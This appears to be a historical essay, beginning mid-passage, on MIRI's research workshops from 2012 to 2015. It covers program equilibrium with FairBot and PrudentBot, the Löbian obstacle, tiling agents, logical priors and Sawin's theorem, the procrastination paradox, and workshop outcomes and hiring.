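- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA plus an axiom stating that PA is consistent. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. Like FairBot, PrudentBot is unexploitable because its first test requires a proof that the opponent cooperates.

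The second test has to use the stronger system, PA+1. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so a proof that it cooperates would make PA inconsistent. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that no such proof exists. PA+1 proves that PA is consistent, and therefore that FairBot defects against DefectBot. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it would defect against FairBot and even against copies of itself.

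FairBot passes the second test when that test uses PA+1, and PA can confirm this by checking the proof. Only the first test remains, so PrudentBot and FairBot each cooperate exactly when PA proves that the other does. They therefore cooperate by the same argument as two FairBots. Two PrudentBots also cooperate, because PrudentBot provably defects against DefectBot and so passes the second test too.

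The table shows how many points each program scores against various opponents.

| Program | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against a reworded copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

### Working out a match without searching for proofs

A direct search through all the proofs in PA would never end if the required proof did not exist. But for programs like FairBot and PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues called modal agents, a short calculation gives the outcome of any match. A modal agent's choice depends only on which statements about its opponent's behaviour are provable. These can be about how the opponent acts against the agent itself or against simpler modal agents from a fixed list, such as DefectBot. The wording of the opponent's code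 doesn't matter, which is why CliqueBot is not a modal agent.

Earlier researchers had also tried to define the outcome of such a match as a fixed point, meaning a pair of actions that is consistent with both programs' rules. In many games there were several fixed points or none. For modal agents, a theorem of provability logic guarantees exactly one. The paper finds it with Kripke's semantics for modal logic. For agents that use only PA and PA+1, this amounts to the following procedure:

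1. In round 0, treat every claim that something is provable as true, and work out what each program does.
2. In each later round, treat "PA proves S" as true if S held in every earlier round. Treat "PA+1 proves S" as true if S held in every earlier round apart from round 0, which we ignore.
3. From round 2 on, stop once a round leaves everything as it was in the round before. The actions in that round are the outcome of the match.

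Round 0 represents an imaginary situation in which PA is inconsistent and therefore proves everything. PA+1 adds the assumption that PA is consistent, which rules out this round. The procedure always ends, because a provability claim that fails in one round also fails in all later ones, and the programs involve only finitely many such claims.

For example, two FairBots both cooperate in round 0. In every later round, each has cooperated in all earlier rounds, so both cooperate again. Against DefectBot, FairBot cooperates in round 0 but defects from round 1 on, because DefectBot defected in round 0. PrudentBot takes one round longer to defect against CooperateBot. Its second test ignores round 0, so it still cooperates in round 1. But CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot in round 1, so the test fails and PrudentBot defects from round 2 on.

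Bárász and Herreshoff wrote a program that worked out such matches, and they used it to check the paper's results. It also helped the group find new agents. According to LaVictoire, the group found nothing better than his earlier attempt until they had this program.

The theory of modal agents also explains why PrudentBot has to check how its opponent acts against DefectBot. Suppose a modal agent checks only how its opponent acts against it, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates back. CooperateBot provably cooperates too, so the agent has the same information about both opponents and must cooperate with both. To tell them apart, it has to check how they act against a third agent.

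### Why PrudentBot is not the best possible program

The participants would have liked to prove that PrudentBot is optimal, but they ran into three obstacles even when they considered only modal agents.

An opponent can reward or punish any behaviour. TrollBot, for instance, cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. A program that always cooperates therefore does better against TrollBot than PrudentBot does. So no sensible definition of optimality can require a program to do best against every opponent.

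One could instead require a program to make the right choice against each opponent, given how that opponent will respond, but no modal agent can meet this requirement. JustBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, regardless of how X treats JustBot. The best policy is therefore to cooperate with FairBot and defect against JustBot. No modal agent can do both, because FairBot and JustBot behave identically towards every modal agent.

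The remaining obstacle is that each modal agent can look only a limited number of steps ahead. The paper describes a series of programs called WaitFairBot, which resemble FairBot but use increasingly strong formal systems. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will cooperate with only finitely many of them. Barasz and colleagues only sketched the proof, because the full version had grown out of proportion to its importance.

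Some readers of LaVictoire's post worried about complicated opponents. It is harder to prove things about a complicated program, so an agent that relies on proofs will tend to defect against it. One reader suggested cooperating with very long programs when the proof search finds nothing. Another answered that a program could then hide its defection by making its code hard to analyse. A third objected that defecting whenever the search fails means defecting against anyone sufficiently smarter than oneself. The reply was that a smart program can look for simple proofs first, act at once on any it finds, and use its more advanced reasoning only if there are none, so that weaker programs can still predict how it will treat them. This seems right for the modal agents in the paper, but it only helps if the smarter program's designer wants it to be predictable.

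Barasz and colleagues did not claim that rational agents would cooperate in real one-shot dilemmas. Real agents rarely get a perfectly reliable copy of each other's source code, and the proof searches could take impossibly long. They also left open what happens in games with several reasonable outcomes. If two players have to split a prize, for example, proofs about each other do not determine which split they should choose.

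### What existed before April, and what the meeting added

MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014) traces who contributed what. Slepnev described FairBot on LessWrong in 2010. In December 2011, he and Nesov published a formal model of updateless decision theory. Two months later, Nisan Stiennon, a Stanford mathematics student, used it to prove cooperation in Peano Arithmetic. Their success inspired LaVictoire, then a mathematics postdoc, to try to formalise Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory.

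LaVictoire thought he had succeeded in April 2012, but he got little reaction online. In July he visited the San Francisco Bay Area for a Center for Applied Rationality workshop and sought out Yudkowsky, Stiennon and Christiano, who encouraged him to continue. In August, Slepnev told him that the proposal had a fatal flaw because of Löb's theorem. LaVictoire repaired it in September by letting the program move up through stronger and stronger formal systems. He called this program Masquerade and began to draft a paper. Slepnev insisted that the paper needed a result about optimality. LaVictoire proposed a definition, but found in October that Masquerade did not satisfy it. Masquerade also failed to cooperate with the original FairBot.

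He gave a tutorial on Masquerade early in the April workshop. While modifying it, the participants arrived at the general notion of a modal agent, and Bárász and Herreshoff then wrote their program. Christiano found PrudentBot near the end of the workshop. Six of the twelve participants co-wrote the paper and thanked the other six in it for their comments.

Before the workshop, this line of research already had a draft, a proof about FairBot and a failed attempt at something better. The workshop brought together people who could fix the problem, after LaVictoire had spent a year making slower progress through posts and occasional visits. This is good evidence that an intensive meeting can help a project that has got stuck. It is much weaker evidence that MIRI could support such projects from the beginning, because most of the participants had jobs at Google or universities, and a grant from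 the US National Science Foundation paid for part of LaVictoire's time.

The paper took another nine months to finish. LaVictoire posted a draft on LessWrong in June 2013. In September, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran found that the claim about WaitFairBot was harder to prove than LaVictoire had expected. Herreshoff worked on a proof, but LaVictoire decided to leave it out. In December, Fallenstein noticed that the draft had not properly shown that a match between modal agents depends only on their logical descriptions, and supplied the missing argument. LaVictoire put the revised paper on a preprint server in January 2014.

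*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) presented the main results at a workshop on agents that have to work together without prior coordination. The workshop was part of the 2014 AAAI conference, one of the main conferences in AI. MIRI's *New Paper* (2014) describes the paper as essentially an abridgement of the earlier version. Such a workshop has a lower bar for acceptance than a journal, but it put the work before people who study interactions between software agents.

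### Later work on robust cooperation

A real program has to stop searching at some point, so a practical FairBot would check only proofs up to a certain length. Barasz and colleagues assumed that their results would carry over if the limit was high enough, since logicians already knew versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) showed in detail that FairBots with limited searches can still cooperate. Critch, who had attended the April workshop, published a version in the Journal of Symbolic Logic in 2019, which gave the idea much stronger outside review than it had received in 2014.

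Others found a way to get robust cooperation without proofs. *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) proposes a program that cooperates with some small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other, but the chain of simulations almost certainly ends because at every step a program may cooperate without simulating. This is much easier to run than a search for proofs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that such programs can also cooperate with programs that rely on proofs.

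MIRI's researchers moved from proofs to probabilistic predictions a few years later. According to *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, this partly overcame the Löbian obstacle but also removed the cooperation that Löb's theorem had made possible, so they had to look for another way to achieve it. FairBot is still used as an example. An appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) rederives FairBot's equilibrium using Löb's theorem.

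### Fallenstein's way round the Löbian obstacle

Löb's theorem helps FairBots cooperate, but it also prevents a program from trusting a successor that uses the same proof system. Fallenstein had suggested a way around this in a 2012 LessWrong post, *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, and the participants developed it further in April.

The post uses a simple game in which a player starts with one point and an adversary presents a computer program each round. The player can stop and keep the score, double it and continue, or self-destruct and lose everything. If the player doubles, the program just presented makes the next decision. The player should therefore accept a program only if it will never self-destruct and will accept only programs that are safe in the same way.

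PA(0) is Peano Arithmetic, and each PA(n+1) is PA(n) plus the assumption that whatever PA(n) proves is true. Because of the Löbian obstacle, a player that uses PA(7) can accept a successor that uses PA(6) but not one that also uses PA(7), so the chain of successors ends at PA(0).

Fallenstein's idea was to add a symbol K for a number that nobody specifies. The system PA_K assumes that whatever PA(K) proves is true, at least for statements that don't mention K. The player accepts a program if PA_K proves that it is "safe for K steps", which means that no chain of up to K acceptances starting from it leads to self-destruction. In outline, the player can accept an exact copy of itself for the following reason:

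1. Suppose K is above 0 and the copy accepts a program p. Then PA_K proves that p is safe for K steps.
2. This proof works whatever number K stands for, so we can replace K by K−1 throughout. We then have a proof in PA(K) that p is safe for K−1 steps.
3. PA_K trusts PA(K), so it concludes that p really is safe for K−1 steps.
4. The copy therefore accepts only programs that are safe for K−1 steps. Since it never self-destructs itself, it is safe for K steps.

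Trust still goes down by one step each time, so this does not violate Löb's theorem. But because K could be any number, the successor can use the same system as its predecessor. Fallenstein called this trick "parametric polymorphism", after a feature of programming languages that lets the same code work for many types of data.

A reader found an error in Fallenstein's first proof, and Fallenstein posted a second attempt. Fallenstein also wondered whether the trick was just a hack that depended on the game's rounds, and whether it would still work for an agent that compares expected payoffs.

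In the comments, Dai suggested that a program could instead recognise successors that are provably equivalent to itself. Yudkowsky objected that similar ideas he and Herreshoff had considered always treated self-modification differently from other actions. Such a program might rewrite its own code but not build the same program out of transistors. Fallenstein's approach doesn't depend on the program recognising itself in this way.

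### How the workshop changed the paper on tiling agents

Yudkowsky brought a draft of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* to the workshop. MIRI reported that he heavily modified it because of the progress there. He and Herreshoff published the revised draft in June, after about two months of researchers' time had gone into it. It covered Fallenstein's approach and an older method of their own.

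The workshop also sharpened the requirement that a program approve its successor by a general argument. A program that had to consider every combination of its successor's actions and observations separately could only approve successors much simpler than itself. A comment under Fallenstein's post dates the resulting "Vingean principle" to the workshop. The principle is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who thought that nobody could predict exactly what a mind smarter than their own would do.

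The published draft used this principle to explain what it means for an agent to trust its successor. It left open the problem of agents that reason with probabilities. It also left open what standard an agent with limited computing power should use for accepting a change, since such an agent cannot find the best possible one, and accepting any change that is merely good enough seems too weak.

In the discussion under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky accepted that people capable of building a safe AI might solve the Löbian obstacle as a side effect. He still thought it worth working on directly, because people learn more from finding out whether a proof works than from arguing in words.

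The problem of probabilistic agents stayed open for a long time. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketched some basic results for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory. They credited Armstrong with noting in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, though he had not shown that such agents would approve successors like themselves.

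## The workshops of July 2013 to May 2014, and the trouble of writing results up

After April, MIRI decided to hold more workshops, with fewer people and fewer topics at each. It held four more in 2013, each a week long, and a nine-day one in May 2014. The details in the table come from MIRI's published list of meetings and review of 2013.

| Dates | Place | Participants | Topics | Chief result |
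|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–14 July 2013 | Berkeley | 8 | Logical uncertainty, Löbian obstacle | A proof that learning all true universal statements has a cost |
| 7–13 September 2013 | Berkeley | 11 | Decision theory | New test problems, some progress on updateless decision theory |
| 23–29 November 2013 | Oxford | 11 | As in July | Partial results, which fed into December |
| 14–20 December 2013 | Berkeley | 13 | As in July | Seven short technical reports |
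| 3–11 May 2014 | Berkeley | 9 | Various | A technical report |

These workshops produced results faster than MIRI could publish them. MIRI still lists the September 2013 results as being written up. It lists the main July result the same way, even though it published that result after 17 months, so the list isn't a reliable guide to what was published.

### July: the price of learning universal statements

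The July workshop built on a proposal that Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability*, had made in 2012. He wanted a prior for sentences of first-order logic, meaning the probabilities a reasoner starts with before it has any evidence. His method builds a theory at random:

1. Pick a sentence at random, favouring short ones. Each extra bit of length halves a sentence's chance of being picked.
2. Discard the sentence if it contradicts the sentences already in the theory or follows from them. Otherwise add it.
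3. Repeat this until no sentences are left to add, or for ever if they never run out.

The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that the resulting theory makes it true. No program can compute this probability exactly, but a program can produce estimates that converge to it. Demski had made little progress on the subject since submitting the paper, and the workshop gave him time to return to it.

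One weakness of the prior is how it handles universal statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A computer can check this for any given number, and logicians call a statement of this kind ("for every n, something checkable holds") a Π1 statement. If the conjecture is true, we would like a reasoner that checks more and more cases to become almost certain of it. But if the reasoner's axioms don't settle the question, the first sentence the random process picks may be "there is a counterexample". No amount of checking will contradict that sentence, so the reasoner always keeps some doubt.

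Haim Gaifman had formulated a condition that removes this doubt. It requires the probability of "φ(n) holds for every n" to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n cases all hold. If we apply it to every sentence of arithmetic, however, every true sentence gets probability 1, and no program can even approximate such probabilities. Demski proposed a change along these lines to his own prior. On 16 July, two days after the workshop, he replied to Laurent (2013) in the mailing-list discussion *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning* that the participants now considered the condition a bad idea. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, had shown that the change led to bad results.

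Sawin's theorem also involves Π2 statements, which have the form "for every n there is an m such that something checkable holds". The conjecture that there are infinitely many twin primes has this form, since it means that for every n there is a larger m such that m and m + 2 are both prime. The theorem is that if a program can approximate a coherent reasoner's probabilities, and the reasoner gives probability 1 to every true Π1 statement, then the reasoner gives probability 0 to some true Π2 statement.

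A relative of the liar sentence shows why. Suppose a program produces better and better estimates of the reasoner's probabilities, one at each step. Let G be the sentence "for every positive k, there is a step after step k at which the estimated probability of G is below 1/k".

1. Suppose G is false. Then there is some k such that the estimate is at least 1/k at every step after step k. This is a true Π1 statement, because we can check each step by running the program. So the reasoner gives it probability 1.
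2. That statement implies that G is false, so the reasoner gives G probability 0. The estimates must then approach 0, but we have just supposed that they stay at or above 1/k. So G can't be false.
3. Since G is true, the estimates fall below 1/2, below 1/3 and so on at later and later steps. They also settle down to a limit, which can only be 0.

G is therefore true, but the reasoner is certain that it is false. The abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014) makes the more cautious claim that some short true Π2 statements get arbitrarily low probabilities in the limit.

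Twin primes roughly illustrate the problem. During a long gap between twin primes, every number we check is further evidence for the universal statement that there are no more. A reasoner guaranteed to believe every true statement of this kind must be quite ready to conclude that something has stopped for good, so it will wrongly conclude this about some things that never stop. The designer of a prior has to accept either these mistakes or some permanent doubt about true universal statements.

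Demski posted his account of the workshop in *Some MIRI Workshop Stuff*, and a reader asked whether Sawin's theorem was a special case of one Gaifman and Marc Snir had published in 1982. Demski thought it probably wasn't, but he had not read enough of their paper to be confident. Another commenter pointed out that Gaifman and Snir studied only probability functions that assign probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic, whereas Sawin's theorem is about those that a program can approximate. This seems a good reason to think the theorem was new, though a referee would normally have settled the question before publication.

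Another reader was suspicious of the whole approach. Löb's theorem shows that something that feels certain to be right is provably wrong, and he saw no reason why replacing certainties with probabilities would fix this. The July theorem was about learning rather than self-trust, but it gave him some support because it was another case where meeting a natural requirement on probabilities meant giving up more than expected.

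MIRI judged that the July workshop had produced less progress per day than the April one. Sawin and Demski wrote their report in July 2013, and MIRI released it on 16 December 2014, using the word "finally" in its announcement. MIRI released two other technical reports the same day, by Soares and Fallenstein, whom it had hired in the meantime (MIRI 2014).

### September and November

The September workshop on decision theory brought together people who had developed MIRI's ideas online, such as Dai and Slepnev, and academics such as the philosopher Kenny Easwaran. They extended the April work on programs that use proofs to cooperate. They also tried to turn vague questions into well-posed problems, partly by inventing test cases.

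One of these was the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem. In the ordinary version, which philosophers have debated since 1969, a very reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects you to leave behind a second box containing a thousand dollars. The September version adds a lottery and a number you have no time to factor, so your choice seems to bear on a fact of arithmetic. Test cases like this help find faults in a decision theory, but they are a modest result for eleven people in a week. MIRI itself claimed only "some progress" on formalising updateless decision theory.

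In November MIRI held its first workshop outside Berkeley, hosted by the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The guests included Catrin Campbell-Moore, then at Munich, and Bas Steunebrink of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA. Steunebrink had worked with Jürgen Schmidhuber on programs that rewrite themselves only when there is good reason to, which was some of the academic work closest to MIRI's on self-modification. The participants did not publish a separate set of results from Oxford, but their work there contributed to the next meeting, three weeks later.

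### December: writing up while the results were fresh

Earlier workshops had taken a long time to produce even drafts, so MIRI set aside time for writing during the week of the December workshop and in the days after it. The participants wrote seven short reports, which MIRI published before the end of the year. John Baez, who had written about the November 2012 result, attended this time and wrote two blog posts about it. Fallenstein recommended one of the posts as an introduction to the workshop's two main themes, which were trust between successive versions of an AI and learning about mathematics from evidence.

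The reports also included work from the earlier meetings, so the new method reduced the backlog of results waiting to be written up. Fallenstein wrote three of the reports, and Yudkowsky, Soares, Nisan Stiennon and Jeremy Hahn wrote one each.

### A pattern that is 90 per cent true

Hahn, a mathematician at Harvard, wrote the report on learning from evidence. Suppose we know only that a property Q holds for exactly 90 per cent of the numbers from 1 to 10^100. We pick a number in that range by some arbitrary formula, say by multiplying π by a huge power of 7, rounding down and keeping the last hundred digits. The probability that Q holds for this number should be about 0.9, but Christiano had noticed that Demski's prior makes it about 0.5.

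Hahn explained why in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*. A smaller case, with a hundred statements of which exactly 90 are true, shows the same thing. Demski's process picks the statements one at a time and in effect tosses a fair coin to decide whether each is true. After about 20 tosses, ten statements have come out false, which is all the case allows, so the other 80 must be true. If the process took the statements in a random order, each would have probability 0.9. But it tends to take the ones with short descriptions first, so those are the ones decided by coin toss. They include statements about a hundred-digit number if a short formula gives that number.

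The reasoner therefore expects about half of the easily described numbers to be exceptions to the pattern, although their descriptions have nothing to do with Q. This would be a serious fault in practice, because we mostly ask about numbers we can describe briefly.

Hahn distinguished this from the more familiar problem of generalising. Most proposals at the time, including Demski's, could learn from examples that a property holds for every odd number, or for 90 per cent of numbers in some range. The difficulty was in applying the 90 per cent figure to a single case. This is harder when a statement belongs to two groups with different frequencies, since the reasoner then has to decide which to use.

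The participants also agreed on four properties that a good prior should have:

- A program can compute it for any finite set of sentences, and can quickly approximate how it changes when we add an axiom.
- As we include more sentences, the probabilities approach a limit that doesn't depend on the order in which we include them.
- A sentence of length ℓ gets a probability of at least 2^−ℓ, unless logic rules it out. This keeps the reasoner from dismissing anything that might turn out to be true.
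- If we learn that 90 per cent of a series of statements are true, each one gets a probability of about 0.9, unless logic requires something else.

Demski's prior had the second and third properties. Hahn thought a program could compute a version of it for finite sets, though probably not quickly. Most of the discussion was about the fourth property, which nobody managed to state precisely.

Some readers thought the mistake was in Hahn's calculation. One of them took three statements, a, b and c, and supposed we learn that exactly one is true. If we list all eight combinations of true and false and keep the three in which exactly one statement is true, each statement gets probability 1/3. He argued that Hahn got a different answer only because Hahn's calculation applied the new information in the middle of the random process, when it should have done so at the end.

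Hahn conceded that he had written the report in a hurry, but he showed that the problem remains. Let q be the sentence "exactly one of a, b and c is true", and suppose the process settles a first, then q, then b and c. In a quarter of all runs, a and q are both true, and in another quarter, q is true but a is false. So if we keep only the runs in which q is true, a has probability 1/2 while b and c have 1/4 each. The statement settled first still gets a different probability from the other two, even though we applied the information about q only at the end.

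Demski wasn't convinced either. He pointed out that learning the 90 per cent figure would also make some theories more likely, such as that Q holds for every number not divisible by 10, and these might push the probability up towards 0.9. This helps when Q follows a simple rule, but not when the pattern is effectively random. The discussion ended with the admission that, in that case, easily described numbers might still get a probability closer to one half.

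Hahn listed three unfinished ideas for a remedy. Christiano suggested choosing the prior that maximises a quantity similar to entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread. Another idea was to compress a series of statements into a shorter one before assigning probabilities. The most promising was to restate the evidence as "a statement from this series, chosen with a preference for short ones, is true with probability 90 per cent". But this requires the reasoner's language to describe the preference for short statements, which would need new symbols and a new definition of coherence.

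*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes how Fallenstein, Demski and Scott Garrabrant later modified the prior to pick random programs instead of random sentences. The pattern problem remained open until logical induction in 2016. MIRI reported then that a logical inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10 per cent to a 7 appearing at a hard-to-predict place in the digits of π.

### An agent that always puts the job off

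The other main theme was the Löbian obstacle, which forces each generation of agents to use a weaker proof system than the last. Herreshoff had found an apparent way out, an infinite series of systems (T1, T2, T3 and so on) in which each system proves that whatever the next one proves is true. Because the series has no last member, every generation can trust the next. He had also shown that the systems are consistent.

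Yudkowsky's report describes what goes wrong. Imagine a new agent each day, with the first using T1, the second T2 and so on. They all want someone to press a button and don't care when. Each agent looks for a proof that a later agent will press it, and presses it only if it can't find one. On day n, the agent can reason as follows:

1. Tomorrow's agent will either press the button or leave it.
2. If it leaves the button, it must have found a proof that a still later agent will press it.
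3. Whatever tomorrow's agent can prove is true, so in that case a still later agent will press it.
4. Either way, someone will press the button after today, so I can leave it.

Every agent can reason like this, so none of them ever presses the button, even though each has proved that some agent will. The systems therefore prove a false statement, even though they are consistent.

Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* states the general result, a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong. If each system in an infinite series extends Peano Arithmetic and proves that the next one is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, then all of them have only unintended models. Such a model contains extra "numbers" larger than every number we can reach by counting. The claim that someone presses the button can be true in the model because the press happens on a day with one of these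 extra numbers, which never arrives. Yudkowsky credited the work mainly to those three and Jacob Hilton, and said that most of it came from earlier workshops.

A commenter in a later discussion saw the paradox as a familiar error about induction. Each agent passes the job to the next, but there's no last agent for whom the argument has to be true. With a deadline, the last agent can't rely on anybody else, so it presses the button, and the agent before it knows this. This diagnosis is right, but a deadline doesn't give MIRI what it wanted, because agents that count down to a last day are in much the same position as agents whose proof systems get weaker with each generation.

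Another possible remedy is to make pressing the button worth less the later it happens. One researcher thought this would probably work but wasn't sure we should want it. It would mean that, for some length of time, a wonderful civilisation that lasts that long and then dies is almost as good as one that lasts for ever.

The problem also affects agents that don't rely on proofs. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* considers agents that consult an imaginary device, which can answer questions about programs that use it. The device may report, without contradicting itself, that the button is certain to be pressed eventually, even though no agent presses it. The probabilistic logic from November 2012 fails in a similar way.

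Fallenstein found a weaker kind of trust that avoids the paradox. Each system in the new series proves only that the next one is consistent, which is enough for it to trust the next system's Π1 theorems. Suppose the next system proves that φ(n) holds for every n, but there is a counterexample. A program could check the counterexample, so the next system would also prove that φ fails there, and it would contradict itself. So if the next system is consistent, there is no counterexample.

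"Someone will eventually press the button" is not a Π1 statement, so the agents can't use this reasoning to put off the job. "The world is not destroyed before a certain time" can be written as one, if a program could in principle simulate the world. Fallenstein thought this might be just the right amount of trust for some safety goals. To cover other goals, the participants combined the method with Fallenstein's April idea of an unspecified number K. Soares wrote up the combination as *Fallenstein's Monster*, because it looked like parts of different things sewn together.

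A reader objected that such a series was useless because, if a program can list the systems, the first proves everything that the later ones do and could be used instead of them. Fallenstein replied that any sound system, including the first, can be strengthened by adding the claim that it is consistent, so by the reader's argument nobody should ever use one. An agent using the first system could also build a successor that used the second but not one that used the first, which is a practical reason to want both.

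The remaining reports were narrower. Stiennon's showed that certain series of theories defined in terms of one another have only one solution, which Sawin had suspected and Fallenstein had doubted. This result is equivalent to Löb's theorem. Another report covered the "5-and-10 problem", in which an agent choosing between five and ten dollars proves that taking the ten would leave it worse off, so it takes the five. What it proved is true only because it never takes the ten. Fallenstein showed that the system in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's tiling paper narrowly avoids this problem, but a simple variant does not. The last report disproved a conjecture that one version of Fallenstein's April method would let an agent rewrite itself without losing mathematical strength.

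MIRI got the speed it wanted, but quality suffered somewhat. Hahn's report still has "[REF]" where two citations should be, and one reader mistook a dash in a formula for a minus sign. But drafts like these are much more useful to outsiders than results that exist only in the participants' memories. Hahn received objections to his calculation while he still remembered the details, whereas readers had to wait until the end of 2014 for the July report.

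Explaining open problems was slow as well. To save researchers' time, MIRI tried having Yudkowsky explain a problem informally in a Facebook group, and Robby Bensinger and others then turned his notes into LessWrong posts. In the Open Philanthropy transcript of October 2013, Yudkowsky named this as his next task. The first post, on how an AI should learn about a world that includes the AI itself, came out in December.

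### The workshops in numbers

In his review of 2013, Muehlhauser counted five workshops with 35 different researchers, plus seven visitors who attended only a first day. Fifteen of the 35 had PhDs, nine of them in mathematics and four in computer science. Three held university posts as assistant professors or higher, and three were women. Most participants were graduate students, postdocs or independent researchers, and almost all were under 30.

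Between June and December, MIRI received 227 serious applications to attend workshops. It judged 60 of them promising and was still processing 47 at the end of the year. Of the promising applicants, 23 attended a workshop in 2013, and about half of those had had little or no earlier contact with MIRI. So the open application form brought in roughly a dozen new people, which is a good result for an institute with one researcher and an unfamiliar subject.

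MIRI asked first-time guests how happy they were, from 0 to 10, that they had come, and the median answer was 8.5. This is encouraging, but the guest lists are a better test of whether guests continued the work, since people can enjoy a week of mathematics without doing any more of it. Of the 35 people on the lists, 21 came to only one workshop that year, though some of them first came in December and had no chance to return. Yudkowsky was the only person who attended all five.

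Muehlhauser thought the workshops had met his three aims, but he admitted that exposing researchers to the problems "didn't lead to as much independent Friendly AI work as I had hoped". This shortfall was important because the subject needed independent work to become a field. The workshops could produce results while MIRI paid for them and Yudkowsky was in the room, but few participants continued the work at home without either.

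Muehlhauser also thought that MIRI had published about as much progress in 2013 as in all the years from 2000 to 2012, possibly more. Counting unpublished work, though, he believed that Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress before 2013 than MIRI and its workshops made during that year. An outsider can't check this. If it is true, MIRI might have gained more by hiring someone to write up Yudkowsky's ideas than by holding another workshop, and Muehlhauser did hope to hire more expository writers in 2014.

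### Muehlhauser's five lessons

One lesson was to keep administrative work away from researchers. Another was that workshops needed more experienced guests, who would know related results and the usual tools and have practice getting papers through peer review. MIRI's guests were bright but had published little, which probably explains part of the delay in writing results up.

Muehlhauser also concluded that a broad community could do much of the research without calling it Friendly AI. He had found related academic work for every open problem Yudkowsky had described. For example, Anatol Rapoport had written about cooperation between similar players in 1966, and computer scientists had studied "adjustable autonomy", or how far a machine should act without human control. Researchers could therefore present many of the problems as ordinary questions in logic, economics or computer science.

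But he thought that people made more progress when they saw the work as Friendly AI research. Someone writing for a mathematics journal could spend all day on a question very close to MIRI's and produce nothing MIRI could use. Academics could still work on the problems for their own reasons, but MIRI would need people who shared its reasons to choose the problems and notice which answers mattered.

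His last lesson was about communication. The top researchers MIRI wanted to work with complained most often that its writing was too informal, or took more effort to follow than they wanted to make. Muehlhauser had long suspected this. These problems plausibly explain the shortage of independent work, since guests can ask questions at a whiteboard but have only the papers after they go home.

### Two hires and a meeting of veterans

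The workshops were most successful as a way of finding staff. Soares studied mathematics and logic for 18 weeks using MIRI's list of recommended courses, then attended the December workshop and wrote one of its reports. Muehlhauser said Soares couldn't have taken part that year without the textbooks on the list. Fallenstein had attended four of the five workshops in 2013 and contributed to most of MIRI's work on self-trust. MIRI hired both in 2014, increasing its full-time researchers from one to three.

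The two had reached MIRI in very different ways. Fallenstein had been posting technical ideas on LessWrong since before the April workshop, and MIRI had been able to judge the quality of that work over a year of workshops. Soares had taught himself the subject in a few months and attended a single workshop. His case suggests that a good reading list can sometimes take the place of a graduate programme, at least for someone unusually determined, but it is only one case. About a dozen people had written to MIRI about the list by the end of 2013, and Soares was the only one Muehlhauser named as having used it to reach a workshop.

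After the reports, the hires also made it easier to write results up, because this was now part of two people's jobs. Even in December, five of the seven reports had come from Yudkowsky and the two future employees.

Nine veterans, including Soares, Fallenstein and all four people from November 2012, worked on a variety of problems at the May 2014 workshop. MIRI didn't hold another research workshop for a year.

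## The introductory workshops of 2015 and the research forum

Between May and August 2015, MIRI held six three-day workshops in Berkeley, each on a single topic. Three were about decision theory, two about logical uncertainty, and one about "Vingean reflection", MIRI's name for reasoning about successors smarter than oneself. Nine people came to the first and eleven to each of the others. MIRI called the workshops introductory. It wanted to bring together researchers from different backgrounds, discuss the open problems in one part of its research agenda, and begin projects with them.

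In 2013 MIRI hoped its workshops would find staff, make its research problems more widely known and produce theorems. By 2015 its most pressing need was staff. Nate Soares, who became executive director at the start of June, said in a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum that month that MIRI was short of talent rather than money. It had three researchers, with a fourth due in August, and he thought it might well hire a handful more by the end of the year. He was counting partly on the workshops to find them, and partly on a summer fellows programme that the Center for Applied Rationality ran in July.

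The guest lists suited the workshops' introductory purpose. Forty outsiders attended one workshop each, and only five of them had been to an earlier MIRI workshop. Many came from universities, and others from Google, Ericsson, the Israel Defense Forces and a Canadian physics institute. MIRI reached more outsiders in the 18 days of these workshops than in the 50 days of its 2013 workshops. Yudkowsky had been the only MIRI researcher at the 2013 workshops, but in 2015 he, Soares, Fallenstein and LaVictoire attended all six workshops, so there was about one member of staff for every two guests.

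The three-day workshops were too short to finish much. The 2013 workshops had spent a day or two on tutorials alone, and the four participants in the November 2012 workshop had needed about a week even though they already knew the problem. Nobody from outside MIRI came to a second workshop that summer, so groups that started something promising had to continue it from several cities. MIRI already had a website where they could do this.

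### Between a closed list and a general blog

Until then, people who worked on MIRI's problems had mostly talked on a closed mailing list that began in 2010 or on LessWrong, which was open to everyone but covered many other subjects. According to *New forum for MIRI research*, academics whom MIRI sent to LessWrong wondered why it discussed polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter alongside decision theory.

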